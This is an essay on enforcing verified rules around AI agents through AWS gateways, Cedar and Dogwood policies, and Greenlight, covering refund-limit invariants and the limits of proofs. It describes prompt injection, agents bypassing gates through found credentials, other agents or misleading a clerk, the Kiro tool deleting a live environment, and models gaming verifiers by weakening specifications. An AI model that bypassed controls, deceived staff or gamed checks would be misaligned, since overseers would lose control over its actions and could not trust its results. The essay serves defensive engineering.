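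Human review can catch errors that the other methods miss, because only people know what they wanted. An experienced loan officer might notice that the rules omit veterans. But reviewers often struggle with formal text, as Vatsa, Hall and Eiers found with access policies. Missing clauses are especially easy to overlook, because nothing on the page draws attention to them. Reviewers could guard against this by listing what they expect before they read the draft, much as Qian and colleagues did for their benchmark.

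Kiro makes review easier by asking questions in plain language. According to Kiro's *Analyze Requirements*, users can choose a suggested fix, write their own answer, or dismiss the question if they left the wording vague on purpose. They can also let a language model answer for them. This saves time, but the model's answer is a guess about whether the shop's owner wanted to delete the record or hide it.

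## Enforcing verified rules around an unverified agent

An organization that has set rules for an agent still needs a way to enforce them. AWS checks each tool call outside the agent, before the call takes effect, so enforcement does not depend on the agent. The company has long experience with this kind of arrangement because its business is running customers' programs that it has no reason to trust.

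### Containing customers' code

Firecracker is the virtual machine monitor behind AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers. It gives each program a small virtual machine, called a guest. A guest cannot directly access the server's disk or network card. Instead, it writes requests into shared memory in a standard format called virtio, and Firecracker reads them and carries them out. Brooker and Desai call this a critical security boundary because it is the most complex interaction between an untrusted guest and the trusted host. If Firecracker mishandled a malformed request, one customer might be able to take over a server that other customers are using.

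Firecracker's engineers check this boundary with Kani, a model checker for Rust code. Kani uses a solver to search for any request contents that would crash a function or break a stated property, whereas an ordinary test tries only the request an engineer chose. If no such contents exist, the property holds whatever the guest writes, within the size and loop limits the engineers set. They have applied Kani to the handling of virtio requests and to the limiter that stops one guest from taking more than its share of disk and network capacity. The proofs cover selected properties of selected functions, but not the rest of Firecracker or the Linux kernel and processor features it relies on to keep guests apart.

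The Nitro Isolation Engine is a newer layer that separates virtual machines on the same server. According to Parno, Amazon used Verus to prove key components of the engine correct. Each proof shows only that one component meets its contract. To conclude that no virtual machine can read another's memory, engineers also have to show that this follows from the contracts together, and to assume that the processor's memory protection works as documented.

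Neither set of proofs assumes anything about the customer's program, so both would apply to a program that an AI model wrote or controls. But both boundaries are designed to keep a program in, and a shop's customer service agent has to send requests out to issue refunds. Firecracker cannot distinguish a proper refund from an improper one, since both are just network traffic, so the requests need to pass through a checkpoint with rules about refunds.

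### AgentCore Policy

AWS's first product of this kind was AgentCore Policy, the Cedar-based service it announced in December 2025. The service works because a language model only produces text. A conventional program called an orchestrator reads that text and makes the tool calls specified in it, so engineers can put a checkpoint between the orchestrator and the tools.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. Models do not reliably distinguish commands from data, so an attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. This attack, called prompt injection, can override the developer's prohibitions. Asking a person to approve every step takes away the agent's autonomy, and people who approve hundreds of steps stop reading them carefully.

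The service works as follows:

1. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and refuses every call that no policy permits.
2. An administrator writes policies in Cedar, or describes them in English and has a language model draft them.
3. Software builds a list of valid tools and parameters from the tools' own descriptions, and rejects drafts that refer to anything else.
4. Cedar's solver-based analysis looks for drafts that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. The results guide the model's corrections.
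5. When the administrator attaches the policies to a gateway, the analysis examines the whole set for conflicts. If it finds an error, the operation fails with an explanation.
6. From then on, Cedar evaluates every call, including its arguments, before the tool runs.

In one of AWS's examples for the fourth step, a draft policy permits refunds for customers whose tier is "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". No customer has both tiers, so the policy permits nothing.

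Like Zelkova, the analysis can compare old and new versions of a policy. In another of AWS's examples, an editor adds a condition to an exception. The exception then applies to fewer orders, so the policy permits more, even though the longer text looks stricter.

The gateway also hides any tool that the policies always forbid. AWS argues that an agent cannot try to use a tool it does not know exists. A model might still guess a common name such as "delete_user", but the gateway would refuse the call, so the guarantee does not depend on hiding the tool.

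A policy can draw on facts that differ in reliability. In AWS's example of a discount for platinum customers, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, but the number of items comes from the model's own tool call. If the customer wanted six items and the call specifies 60, it still satisfies the policy. Cedar can limit what the model requests, but it cannot check the request against what the customer wanted.

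### Greenlight

On December 1, 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which adds more analysis before the rules take effect. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the process. Greenlight begins by denying the agent access to all tools and network destinations. A team chooses which connections to open and which documents a language model should use to draft the rules, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.

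People approve the rules before they take effect. To help them, Greenlight shows which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed change would block. A log of past calls contains plenty of legitimate work but usually few attacks, so it is more useful for finding rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose.

Greenlight deploys the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both enforce the rules outside the agent's software, so the agent cannot edit them. Teams can later give Greenlight records of what the agent has done, and Greenlight proposes rule updates for the teams to approve.

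The analyst Frank Dickson points out in CBINEWS that enforcing rules outside the agent was not new. AgentCore Policy already did so, and Microsoft released an open-source toolkit for the same purpose in April 2026. Dickson credits Greenlight with three additions. A solver searches the possible orders of an agent's tool calls for one that breaks a rule. Rules can depend on what has already happened during a task. The service also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

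An agent that can read customer records and send email to outsiders has such a pair of permissions. Each call looks routine when a gateway checks it alone, but together they could leak the customer database. A team could block this route with a rule that forbids outside email once the agent has read a customer record. However, the agent could then no longer look up an order and write to the customer about it, unless the team added an exception for the customer's own address.

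Default denial also has limits. In the same article, the analyst Shashi Bellamkonda asks what happens when an agent attempts something nobody wrote a rule for. The gateway blocks any tool the team never approved, but it allows an unforeseen use of an approved tool as long as the call meets the written conditions. Bellamkonda notes that a finance department can set a refund limit, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers.

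### Why the guarantee does not depend on the model

The AI model inside the agent can be as opaque as ever, because the guarantee comes from an argument about the system's state. For a shop, the state might be how much it has refunded on each order. Engineers choose a condition that should always hold and establish two facts about it:

- The condition holds at the start.
- If the condition holds and the gate permits a call, the condition still holds after the call.

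A refused call changes nothing. The condition therefore holds after the first call, so it also holds after the second, and so on for as long as the agent runs. This is the same reasoning that Cook's tools apply to loops, with the agent's next call taking the place of the next pass. Let *I*(*s*) mean that the condition holds in state *s*, and let *s*<sub>0</sub> be the starting state. The two facts are then:

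*I*(*s*<sub>0</sub>)

*I*(*s*) ∧ permitted(*s*, *c*) → *I*(next(*s*, *c*)), for every state *s* and every call *c*

These formulas contain nothing about the model's weights, training or goals. "Every call" includes calls from a competent agent, a confused one and one following an attacker's instructions.

The argument also avoids having to check every sequence of calls. An agent with ten tools can make 20 calls in 10<sup>20</sup> sequences, even if each tool's inputs never vary. Engineers who use the two facts need only show, for each tool, that any permitted call preserves the condition. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports AWS's claim a little differently, saying that a policy shown to hold in one scenario will hold in any other. One scenario would prove very little. The proof works because its second fact covers all states and calls.

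This is a safety property, not a liveness property, so an agent that makes no calls satisfies it. The argument also assumes that the state changes only through permitted calls. If a clerk can issue refunds through another system, the condition can fail even when the gate works correctly.

### A limit on refunds

A shop wants its agent to refund no more than $100 on any order. Someone writes the rule "no refund above $100", and the gate enforces it. The agent then refunds $80 twice on the same order. The gate allows both refunds because each is below $100, but the shop has paid out $160.

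Let *R* be the total already refunded on the order and *a* the amount of the next refund, which must be positive. The shop wants *R* ≤ 100 to hold always. It holds at the start, when *R* is 0. To test the second fact, a solver looks for a permitted refund that breaks the condition:

*R* ≤ 100 ∧ *a* ≤ 100 ∧ *R* + *a* > 100

The values *R* = 80 and *a* = 80 satisfy this formula, and they describe exactly what the agent did. A better rule permits a refund only if *R* + *a* ≤ 100. The solver's question then becomes:

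*R* ≤ 100 ∧ *R* + *a* ≤ 100 ∧ *R* + *a* > 100

The last two parts contradict each other, so no solution exists. Under the new rule, no sequence of refunds can take the total above $100. The table shows the results of four consecutive calls under each rule.

| Call | "No refund above $100" | "No more than $100 per order" |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $80 on order 17 | Allows | Allows |
| Refund $80 on order 17 | Allows | Denies |
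| Refund $20 on order 17 | Allows | Allows |
| Refund $80 on order 18 | Allows | Allows |

A solver can also raise a false alarm. Suppose the shop instead allows one refund per order, of at most $100. This rule is safe too, but the solver might return a state in which the shop has refunded $80 and the number of refunds is zero. The rule would then permit another $80. The agent can never reach that state, because the first $80 would have raised the number of refunds to one. Engineers rule it out by strengthening the condition, here by adding that if the number of refunds is zero, then *R* is zero. The proof then succeeds. Finding such additions is the same work as finding a loop invariant.

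### Keeping count

The better rule requires a record of earlier requests, which Cedar does not keep. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar gives the same answer to the same request regardless of what happened before. This makes policies easier to audit and analyze, but it also means Cedar by itself treats the second $80 refund exactly like the first.

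AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 to support rules that depend on past events. These rules can require that something happened earlier, count how often it happened or add up amounts. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and AgentCore Policy supports both. A language model can draft Dogwood policies, as it can Cedar policies. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* starts from a document that a bank's compliance team wrote for its human staff.

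According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the gateway records a "request" event for each authorized call and a "response" event if the tool then succeeds. It records an "error" event if a call is denied or fails. When a rule adds up requests, the total includes the one the gateway is deciding on, so a shop can forbid any refund that would bring total refunds above $100.

Whether a rule adds up requests or responses matters when an agent makes several calls at once. In AWS's example, as InfoQ reports it, an agent sends three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 against a $5,000 limit. A rule that adds up responses lets all three through because none has returned a response yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. Counting requests is safer, but it can be too strict. If the gateway authorizes an $80 refund and the payment system then rejects it, the $80 still counts toward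 the limit.

The count also covers less than the shop might expect. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can use only events from the current session, going back at most 24 hours. The caller supplies the session's ID, so a new ID starts a new count. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls in a session is not a security control against a "determined caller". Limits on totals have the same weakness. Changing the rules ends all open sessions and clears their history. Each session belongs to one user, according to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), so agents working for two employees could each refund $80 on order 17.

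The Dogwood rule therefore enforces a limit per order, per session and per day. A shop that wants a limit for the life of an order should store the total with the order and have the refund tool check it. Many payment systems already do something similar. The rule at the gate is still useful as a second barrier, especially if trusted software, rather than the agent, chooses the session ID.

Rules that depend on history are harder to analyze. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's analysis tools do not support its history conditions. A company that adopted Dogwood in August could forbid dangerous sequences but could not check those rules with Cedar's solver-based tools. AWS seems to be using Greenlight's search through possible call orders to restore some of that assurance. Dickson says that some questions never reach a conclusion, so the search will not always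 succeed.

The number of policies may also be a problem. LoanLogics, a mortgage audit company that plans to use Greenlight, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks. AgentCore allows only 25 history-based policies per policy engine, each with at most three history operators. LoanLogics would have to write most of its rules to work on one call at a time, or combine them.

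### AWS's arithmetic

Matt Garman, the head of AWS, introduced Greenlight with a calculation. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes him as saying that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops gives "about a 35% success rate". The exact figure is slightly higher:

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.368, or about 37%

This is the chance that an agent makes no errors in 1,000 steps, if errors are independent. It equals the success rate only if a single error ruins the task. Agents often notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent repaired nine errors out of ten, the chance of finishing without an uncorrected error would be 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 90%.

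Small error rates do add up over long tasks, as Garman says, but a gate can block only the errors that break a written rule. In the refund example, refunding $30 to a customer who was owed $40 breaks no rule, and neither does refunding the wrong customer. The table assumes that one error in five breaks a rule and that the agent does not repair the others. The one-in-five figure is invented for illustration.

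| Arrangement | Chance that the agent breaks a rule at least once in 1,000 steps | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 18% | 37% |
| Gate; the agent recovers whenever the gate blocks a call | 0% | 45% |
| Gate; a blocked call ends the task | 0% | 37% |

The gate eliminates rule violations, which may be the most harmful errors. It improves the success rate only modestly, and only if the agent can find a permitted way to continue after a refusal. If half of all errors broke a rule, the figure in the second row would rise to about 61%.

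AWS's marketing mixes these two measures. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) quotes Preethi C N, the director of AgentCore, promising "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". That reasonably describes the first column, provided the gate works and every call passes through it. Garman's 37% belongs in the second column, and no rule about refunds can raise it to 100%.

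Some rules catch ordinary mistakes as well as violations. An agent might look up a customer, get the account number wrong and send the money to someone else. AWS's documentation has a rule for this that permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The rule blocks invented account numbers, but an agent could still look up the wrong real account and pay it. An attacker could cause this through prompt injection if the agent can look up any account.

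### What "mathematically proven" can mean

Advertising for products like Greenlight can leave customers unsure what AWS has proved. Rules can be consistent without the gate enforcing them, and proving the gate's code correct is a further task.

Solvers are good at checking whether policies conflict. In one of AWS's examples, one policy permits refunds below $100 to gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 to gold and platinum customers. Because a forbid policy overrides a permit policy, gold customers get no refunds, and the analysis reports the conflict. But policies that pass this check can still be bad. A single policy permitting refunds of up to a million dollars would pass because there is no other policy for it to conflict with.

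Enforcement depends on how a company sets up the gateway. AgentCore can run policies in a mode that logs its decisions without blocking any tool calls, which is useful for trials. A faulty setup can also fail safely, since AWS's documentation says the gateway denies every tool call if it lacks permission to evaluate policies.

A perfectly enforced rule can still fail to set the limit a company intended. AWS's post on temporal policies describes a bank whose agent may trade at most $60,000 per session. As printed, the rule adds up amounts attached to price look-ups instead of trades, so trading would never bring the agent closer to the limit. Correcting the action's name would not be enough, because the post writes the limit as a permit policy, next to another permit policy that allows any trade below $25,000 without special approval. A call needs only one permit, so the agent could make $15,000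 trades all day. The spending-limit example in AWS's documentation avoids this problem by using a forbid policy, which no permit can override.

Proofs of the gate's code are the least complete. The gateway runs the Rust version of Cedar, which has been randomly tested against the proven Lean model but not proved equivalent to it. That testing is strong evidence that Cedar decides correctly on the information it receives.

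When a rule depends on past events, Cedar relies on other software for information about them. Dogwood turns each condition about the past into a field, which its interpreter fills in from the event log before Cedar decides. If the log is missing the first $80 refund, Cedar will approve the second, correctly applying the rule to incomplete information. Cedar's proofs do not cover the log, the interpreter or the gateway that receives the calls. According to InfoQ, anyone who runs Dogwood must provide trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, among other things. AWS does not recommend Dogwood's open-source interpreter for production use.

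DARPA's helicopter had a simple rule and a proof about the code that enforced it. Greenlight applies its proofs mainly to the rules, which are far more complicated, and relies on tested software to enforce them. This seems sensible, because if a shop's agent pays out $160 on a $100 limit, the cause is more likely to be a rule that counted the wrong thing than a bug in Cedar.

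## What a verified perimeter leaves out

At Greenlight's launch, Wheatley reported that the service uses mathematical logic to prove that agents will stay within strict boundaries and always follow their rules. Such a proof depends on an accurate model of the agent's environment that covers its tools, its users and their surroundings. For example, to prove that no series of permitted calls can refund more than $100 on a shop's order, engineers need to describe how each call changes the total refunded. If that description is wrong, the shop can refund too much even if the proof has no errors.

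Let *A* stand for all the assumptions and *I* for the condition that should always hold. The proof establishes

*A* → *I*.

If *A* is false, this statement remains true but gives the shop no information about its refunds. When *A* consists of several assumptions, *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>*n*</sub>, the probability that the condition fails is at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption fails:

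P(not *I*) ≤ P(not *A*<sub>1</sub>) + … + P(not *A*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Suppose a proof has four assumptions, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The proof then limits the chance of an overpayment that year to 4%. Better knowledge of the payment system might lower that figure, but a better solver cannot.

The assumptions can fail if a tool misreports what it did, an agent reaches the payment system without passing through the gate, or a permitted action has effects that the model omits. People may also act on what the agent tells them.

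### Tools that misreport

The industry analyst Frank Dickson praises AWS for being open about Greenlight's assumptions. He says in CBINEWS that AWS's documentation has a limitations page listing what each kind of result depends on, including how the analysis rounds numbers. The table gives four of the limits he mentions, with examples from a shop.

| What Greenlight's analysis depends on | How this could fail in a shop |
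|---|---|
| Tools report correctly what they did | An identity check returns "verified" for an impostor |
| The rules or the tool call supply the relevant facts | A rule requires a manager's approval, but nothing identifies who is a manager |
| Values are spelled as the rule expects | A rule forbids payments to "Acme Ltd", and the agent pays "ACME Limited" |
| The agent uses the runtime and gateway that the customer named | The agent reaches the payment system through another gateway |

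Missing a spelling is more dangerous in a forbid rule, where the payment goes through, than in a permit rule, where the gate blocks a legitimate payment, which is inconvenient but safe. Covering every variant is hard because Cedar offers only wildcards and has no regular expressions, a common notation for flexible text patterns, according to *Limitations*, an AWS documentation page for AgentCore Policy. The pattern `Acme*` would match "Acme Limited" but not "ACME Limited", and it would also match an unrelated company called Acme Bakery. A rule based on account numbers would avoid the problem, provided each company has only one account.

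The gate's record can also be wrong when the tool works correctly. Suppose the shop's payment system sends a customer $80, but the network drops its reply. The gateway records an error, and the agent tries again. If the gate's rule adds up successful responses, the total is still zero, so the gate permits the second refund and the customer receives $160. A rule that adds up requests would block the second refund.

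If the shop's environment model included the assumption that a failed call never moves money, the shop could prove that either rule keeps refunds within the limit. Only the rule that adds up requests would also work in a model where a call can pay out and then report a failure. Engineers therefore have to know how the payment system behaves when something goes wrong before they can choose the right rule. Many payment systems also accept a unique number with each request and ignore repeats of that number, which would stop the second payment wherever the error arose.

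### Routes around the gate

Pogorelec reports that an agent cannot change or bypass Greenlight's policies. Whether it can bypass them depends on what else it can reach. Frank Dickson describes a warning in AWS's documentation that the permission check covers only the runtime and gateway the customer names. The check does not confirm that the agent cannot reach another gateway.

A coding agent, for instance, might find a password for the payment system in an old configuration file, connect to the system directly and make a payment that the gate has no record of. An agent without permission to issue refunds might also ask another agent that has permission to issue one. Greenlight's preview does not yet support multi-agent systems, but AWS plans to add that support.

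Companies can close many of these routes by restricting access to the system that receives the requests. If the payment system accepts requests only from the gateway, a password in a file is of no use to the agent. The shop then needs to establish who can reach one system, rather than everything the agent might try. AWS's older tools, Zelkova for access policies and Tiros for network connections, are well suited to checking this. Combining them with Greenlight would give a company a much better argument that every refund passes through the gate, though employees could still issue refunds by hand.

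### Permitted requests that cause harm elsewhere

A gate can check every call and still permit harm that its rules don't describe. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* gives examples from the company's open-source toolkit for governing agents. The toolkit can stop an agent from calling a tool that deletes files, but it does not detect whether the text an agent sends to a permitted tool is false. It also does not recognize a harmful sequence of actions that are each allowed. Greenlight searches through possible call orders and can find such a sequence, but only if the rules and the model of the tools capture what makes the result harmful.

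One commenter on Andrew Dickson's essay about the limits of formal verification took this problem further. The commenter likes proof-carrying code and thinks engineers could prove that a C program has no buffer overflows or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. With more work, they might prove that a program always behaves as specified, whatever an attacker sends it. But if the program also sends requests to other computers, one of them might be running version 5.1.32 of the MySQL database, with a flaw that a certain sequence of ordinary requests would trigger. The commenter asked how anyone could even state the requirement that the program never sends such a sequence.

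The two requirements differ in what they cover. Let *P*(*i*) be what the program does on input *i*. Proving the program secure means showing that

*P*(*i*) meets the specification, for every input *i*.

To prove it harmless to others, engineers would have to show that

*P*(*i*) does not damage *r*, for every input *i* and every outside system *r*.

Engineers can reason about every input to the program because they have its code, but they do not have the code of every system on the internet, and many of those systems' flaws are still unknown. They could forbid the program to contact any other system, but then it would be of little use. The commenter expects the same problem to be much harder in biology, where a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would have to cover all its indirect effects on living things.

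This concern seems right for an agent that can browse the whole web. It is less serious for a shop's agent that contacts only three systems, since the shop can examine all three. Greenlight blocks all network destinations by default, which helps keep the list of systems to examine short.

Proofs about the receiving systems can help even more. Claude's no-crash proofs for 123 open-source libraries hold regardless of who sent the input or why, so they cover attackers and clumsy agents equally. Omohundro's plan to make infrastructure safe against AI attacks relies on the same idea. If MySQL came with a proof that no sequence of requests could corrupt its data, nobody would need to prove that a particular agent won't corrupt it. But the owners of the receiving systems would have to do this work, and an agent's developer cannot make them.

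### Whether physics can supply the model

For agents that control machines, the environment model must also describe physical objects. Andrew Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having the complete rules that a proof would need. Omohundro replied that physics has complete enough rules for everyday purposes. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience. Omohundro puts the limit of this theory at energies of about 10<sup>11</sup> electron volts, while chemical bonds involve less than 10 electron volts. A hostile AI would therefore find it extremely hard to create conditions that the theory does not cover.

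Engineers do not calculate with this theory directly. Omohundro describes how the rules for designing a chip rest on models of circuits, which rest on models of electricity and materials. He expects AI to help formalize all of these in proof assistants such as Lean.

Another commenter objected that having the right fundamental laws does not give engineers a usable model. Nobody could work out how water freezes under high pressure from quantum field theory alone. Engineers use approximations that suit one purpose, such as estimating friction or designing an optical fiber, and take many of their numbers from experiments. They also build things much stronger than the calculations require, to allow for effects they cannot model.

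Omohundro answered a related objection by pointing out that a proof does not have to predict every detail. His example is a weight bouncing on a spring. If *m* is its mass, *v* its speed, *x* its distance from the resting position and *k* the stiffness of the spring, the energy

*E* = ½*mv*<sup>2</sup> + ½*kx*<sup>2</sup>

never changes. Since the first term cannot be negative, *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per meter, the weight always stays within 10 centimeters of its resting position. This holds forever, and nobody has to simulate the motion.

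The proof assumes that nothing else pushes the weight. A push that adds 3 joules would double the limit to 20 centimeters. For a real machine, someone has to establish how hard a person, the wind or another machine might push it, which can't be derived from the laws of physics.

Omohundro also cited the millions of bridges that stand for decades as evidence that engineering models are reliable. A critic replied that the design rules for bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that followed every rule and still failed. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, so he wants to replace them with proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of attacker.

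Proving that a system is safe from an attack requires a model detailed enough to include the attack. In the discussion, Omohundro cited the 2024 collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which killed six people after a container ship lost power and struck a pier. He asked what designs guaranteed against such failures would be worth. A reader pointed out that it is unclear how detailed the model of the ship should be. A model based on fundamental physics would be impossible to analyze. In a circuit diagram, power sources never fail, so proving that the ship keeps its power would be trivial and worthless. Omohundro accepted that nobody can prevent all physical failures, and said the aim should be to limit their probability and the damage they do.

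Omohundro's own example of Rowhammer is perhaps the best evidence for his critics. In the usual model of computer memory, reading one cell has no effect on its neighbors. In real chips, an attacker who repeatedly accesses certain cells can flip bits in nearby cells and use this to extract cryptographic keys. The physics is well understood, and people designed the chips to match the digital model, but the model still left out an effect that attackers could use. Omohundro is probably right that physics does not rule out good models of machines, but the debate about fundamental laws does little to show that engineers will include the effects that matter.

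### People who act on what an agent says

An agent can also affect the world through a person. Suppose the gate refuses a refund, and the agent tells a clerk that a manager has approved it. If the clerk believes this and issues the refund from another system, the agent has caused the payment without making a forbidden call.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. AWS's FinOps Agent helps companies manage their cloud spending. AWS warns users that the accuracy of the agent's cost data depends on the systems that supply it, and that the language model's output is probabilistic. It also makes users responsible for their decisions and recommends human review where appropriate. A rule forbidding the agent to switch off servers would not stop an employee from switching one off because the agent wrongly described it as unused.

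Nobody has a precise model of how employees respond to an AI agent's advice, but a proof doesn't need one if it assumes that employees might do anything their permissions allow. If the agent can refund up to $100 on an order and a clerk can refund up to $500, the shop can lose at most $600 on that order, however persuasive the agent is. If the clerk can refund any amount, the shop's possible loss is unlimited. A company that deploys an agent therefore has reason to review its employees' permissions as well as the agent's.

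This method works for money because the clerk's actions also pass through a computer. It does not work when the agent gives a patient bad medical advice or persuades a manager to hire the wrong person, because no gate checks what the patient or manager does next.

### Failures at AWS

AWS has long experience with systems that fail even though each part follows its rules. Brooker and Desai describe metastable failures, in which an event pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the event ends. They write that even simple systems can fail this way, and that most systems whose clients retry after a timeout are at risk.

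Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A client that gets no answer within a second abandons the request and retries, up to three times. A brief surge creates a backlog of several seconds, so every request times out and clients send each one four times. The server now receives 800 × 4 = 3,200 requests a second, and almost all of its work goes to requests that clients have already abandoned.

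The surge may have lasted only a few seconds, but the overload continues without it. Reducing demand from 800 to 700 would not help, because 700 × 4 is still 2,800. Demand would have to fall below 250 before the server could catch up. Brooker and Desai describe the same pattern, in which a small reduction in load is not enough for recovery.

In this example, no client breaks a rule and the server never returns wrong data. Formal models of distributed systems usually cover safety and liveness, but Brooker and Desai say some behavior of real systems does not fit neatly into either. A gate around an AI agent has the same weakness. If a thousand agents each retry a permitted database query, the gate may approve every call even though the calls together overload the database. A limit on the total rate would help, but only if someone had thought of the problem and knew how much the database could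 handle.

The DynamoDB outage of October 2025 did not contradict any proof, because engineers had no formal model of the system that failed. The program that deleted the live traffic plan was supposed to delete old plans, so a gate that checked only whether it had permission to delete an old plan would have allowed the deletion. To prevent the outage, the gate would also have had to check whether the old plan was now in use, and keep that status from changing before the deletion took place.

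AWS's summary of the outage also includes an example of misleading reports. As AWS's systems recovered, new servers came into service before their network settings had reached them, so some health checks failed even though the machines were healthy. The load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, took those machines out of service and put them back when the next check succeeded. Engineers eventually turned off the automatic response to failed checks. A proof that load balancers remove only machines that fail their health checks would have held throughout. AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when checks fail, which helps even when the reports are wrong.

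Another incident involved an AI agent directly. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let the coding tool Kiro make changes to a live system the previous December. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the system's environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured an access role, which could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual changes. It also said that the interruption affected only the Cost Explorer service in one region, and that the company had since added safeguards such as mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

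Amazon's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that a perimeter would have been enough. An access role is a perimeter, and by Amazon's account this one permitted more than it should have. Software that enforced the role perfectly would still have allowed the deletion. The incident is better evidence for reviewing agents' permissions than for any claim about how often AI tools cause outages.

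### Ways to narrow the gaps

Frank Dickson advises companies to treat every result of the form "verified, provided that…" as a list of things they still have to check. They should also name a person responsible for each rule, as they would for a firewall. It would help to name a person responsible for each assumption too. At the shop, for example, somebody should be responsible for knowing whether the payment system can report an error after it has paid out.

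Narrower permissions reduce how much the environment model has to describe. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* reports on an AWS demonstration in which sales and finance employees use the same agent to look up customers. Sales staff need contracts and pricing strategies, while finance staff need invoices and payment records. The services that hold the data, rather than the agent, control what each employee may see. An attacker who took over the agent during a salesperson's request should therefore still be unable to get the payment records.

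Having fewer tools also makes dangerous combinations easier to find. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, more than most reviewers would examine carefully, while an agent with six tools has 15.

Companies can also monitor whether a system behaves as its model predicts, as AWS does with PObserve. A shop could compare the gate's refund total with its bank's records every hour. This would reveal payments that bypassed the gate and payments that the payment system had wrongly reported as failures. Using the bank's records matters because the gate's own log would repeat any errors in the payment system's reports.

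Monitoring finds a problem only after it has happened, so its value depends on how much damage can occur before the next check. If the payment system itself allows at most 30 refunds an hour and $100 per refund, the agent can pay out no more than $3,000 between hourly checks, even if the gate's count is wrong. Without those limits, the agent could pay out far too much within the hour.

Making actions reversible reduces the damage further. The shop could hold each refund for a day, which would leave time for the hourly check to find errors. A coding agent could move files to an archive instead of deleting them, as long as it had no permission to empty the archive. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending a customer's records to a stranger. Frank Dickson recommends that a person stay involved in these actions until the rules have proved reliable. He also recommends that companies first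 run new rules in a mode that only logs what they would block.

Engineers can test the environment model before they rely on it by checking whether it allows each result recorded in past calls. If, in the model, a failed refund never moves money, a single failed refund that appears on the bank statement shows that the model is wrong.

Finding no mismatch is weaker evidence, but it limits how common mismatches are likely to be. If a fraction *p* of calls contradict the model, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent calls is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 3,000 calls without a mismatch, the engineers can be fairly confident that fewer than one call in 1,000 contradicts the model. An agent that makes 100,000 calls a year might still encounter up to 100 such cases. The estimate also assumes that future calls resemble past ones. Omohundro makes the general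 point that attackers deliberately look for rare cases, so an average over ordinary use gives little protection against them.

Engineers can deliberately cause some rare cases. AWS sells a service that injects faults, such as failed servers and delayed responses, into a customer's systems. Brooker and Desai report that Amazon's store ran 733 experiments with it before its 2024 Prime Day sale. They also cite a 2014 study in which incorrect handling of nonfatal errors triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures examined. The shop could likewise cut the connection just after the payment system sends $80 and watch what the agent and the gate do next.

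For overloads, AWS increasingly simulates how queues and delays develop over time. It can build some of these simulations from models engineers have already written in TLA+ or P. Brooker and Desai caution that modeling a system's stability takes a lot of work. But in the retry example, even a rough simulation would show that the server cannot recover at 700 requests a second, and the engineers could then change how often clients retry.

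## When the author of the code optimizes against the checker

AWS has always planned for hostile users. A customer's program can send Firecracker any request, but it cannot change Firecracker, its specification or its proofs. The engineers who wrote those wanted them to be correct, and would have treated a proof that passed for the wrong reason as a bug.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the reward is for acceptance by a verifier, a program that passes through a loophole earns as much as a correct one. The model can therefore learn to exploit loopholes without any wish to deceive.

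A proof against hostile users covers every input to one fixed program. To trust an optimizing author, people need a claim about every program and proof the author might submit:

the checker accepts → the program meets the specification → the program does what people wanted

AWS's engineers also relied on both arrows, but they were not looking for exceptions. Lean's reference manual similarly distinguishes an honest proof attempt, which may contain mistakes, from a possibly malicious one that tries to mislead. It says the difference matters a lot and recommends additional steps in some circumstances.

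### Accepted but wrong

Suppose the task is to find the first position of a number in a list. An accepted program can still be wrong in four ways:

- The author weakens the specification, for example by dropping the word "first".
- The author tells the verifier to assume a step of the proof.
- A flaw in the trusted base lets a false proof through.
- The specification is silent about something that matters. The program finds the right position but takes an hour, or copies the list to a public log.

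How often this happens depends on how hard the honest route is. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct and accepted, and *q* the chance that it is wrong and accepted. If the author retries until the checker accepts, the chance that the result is wrong is

*q* / (*p* + *q*).

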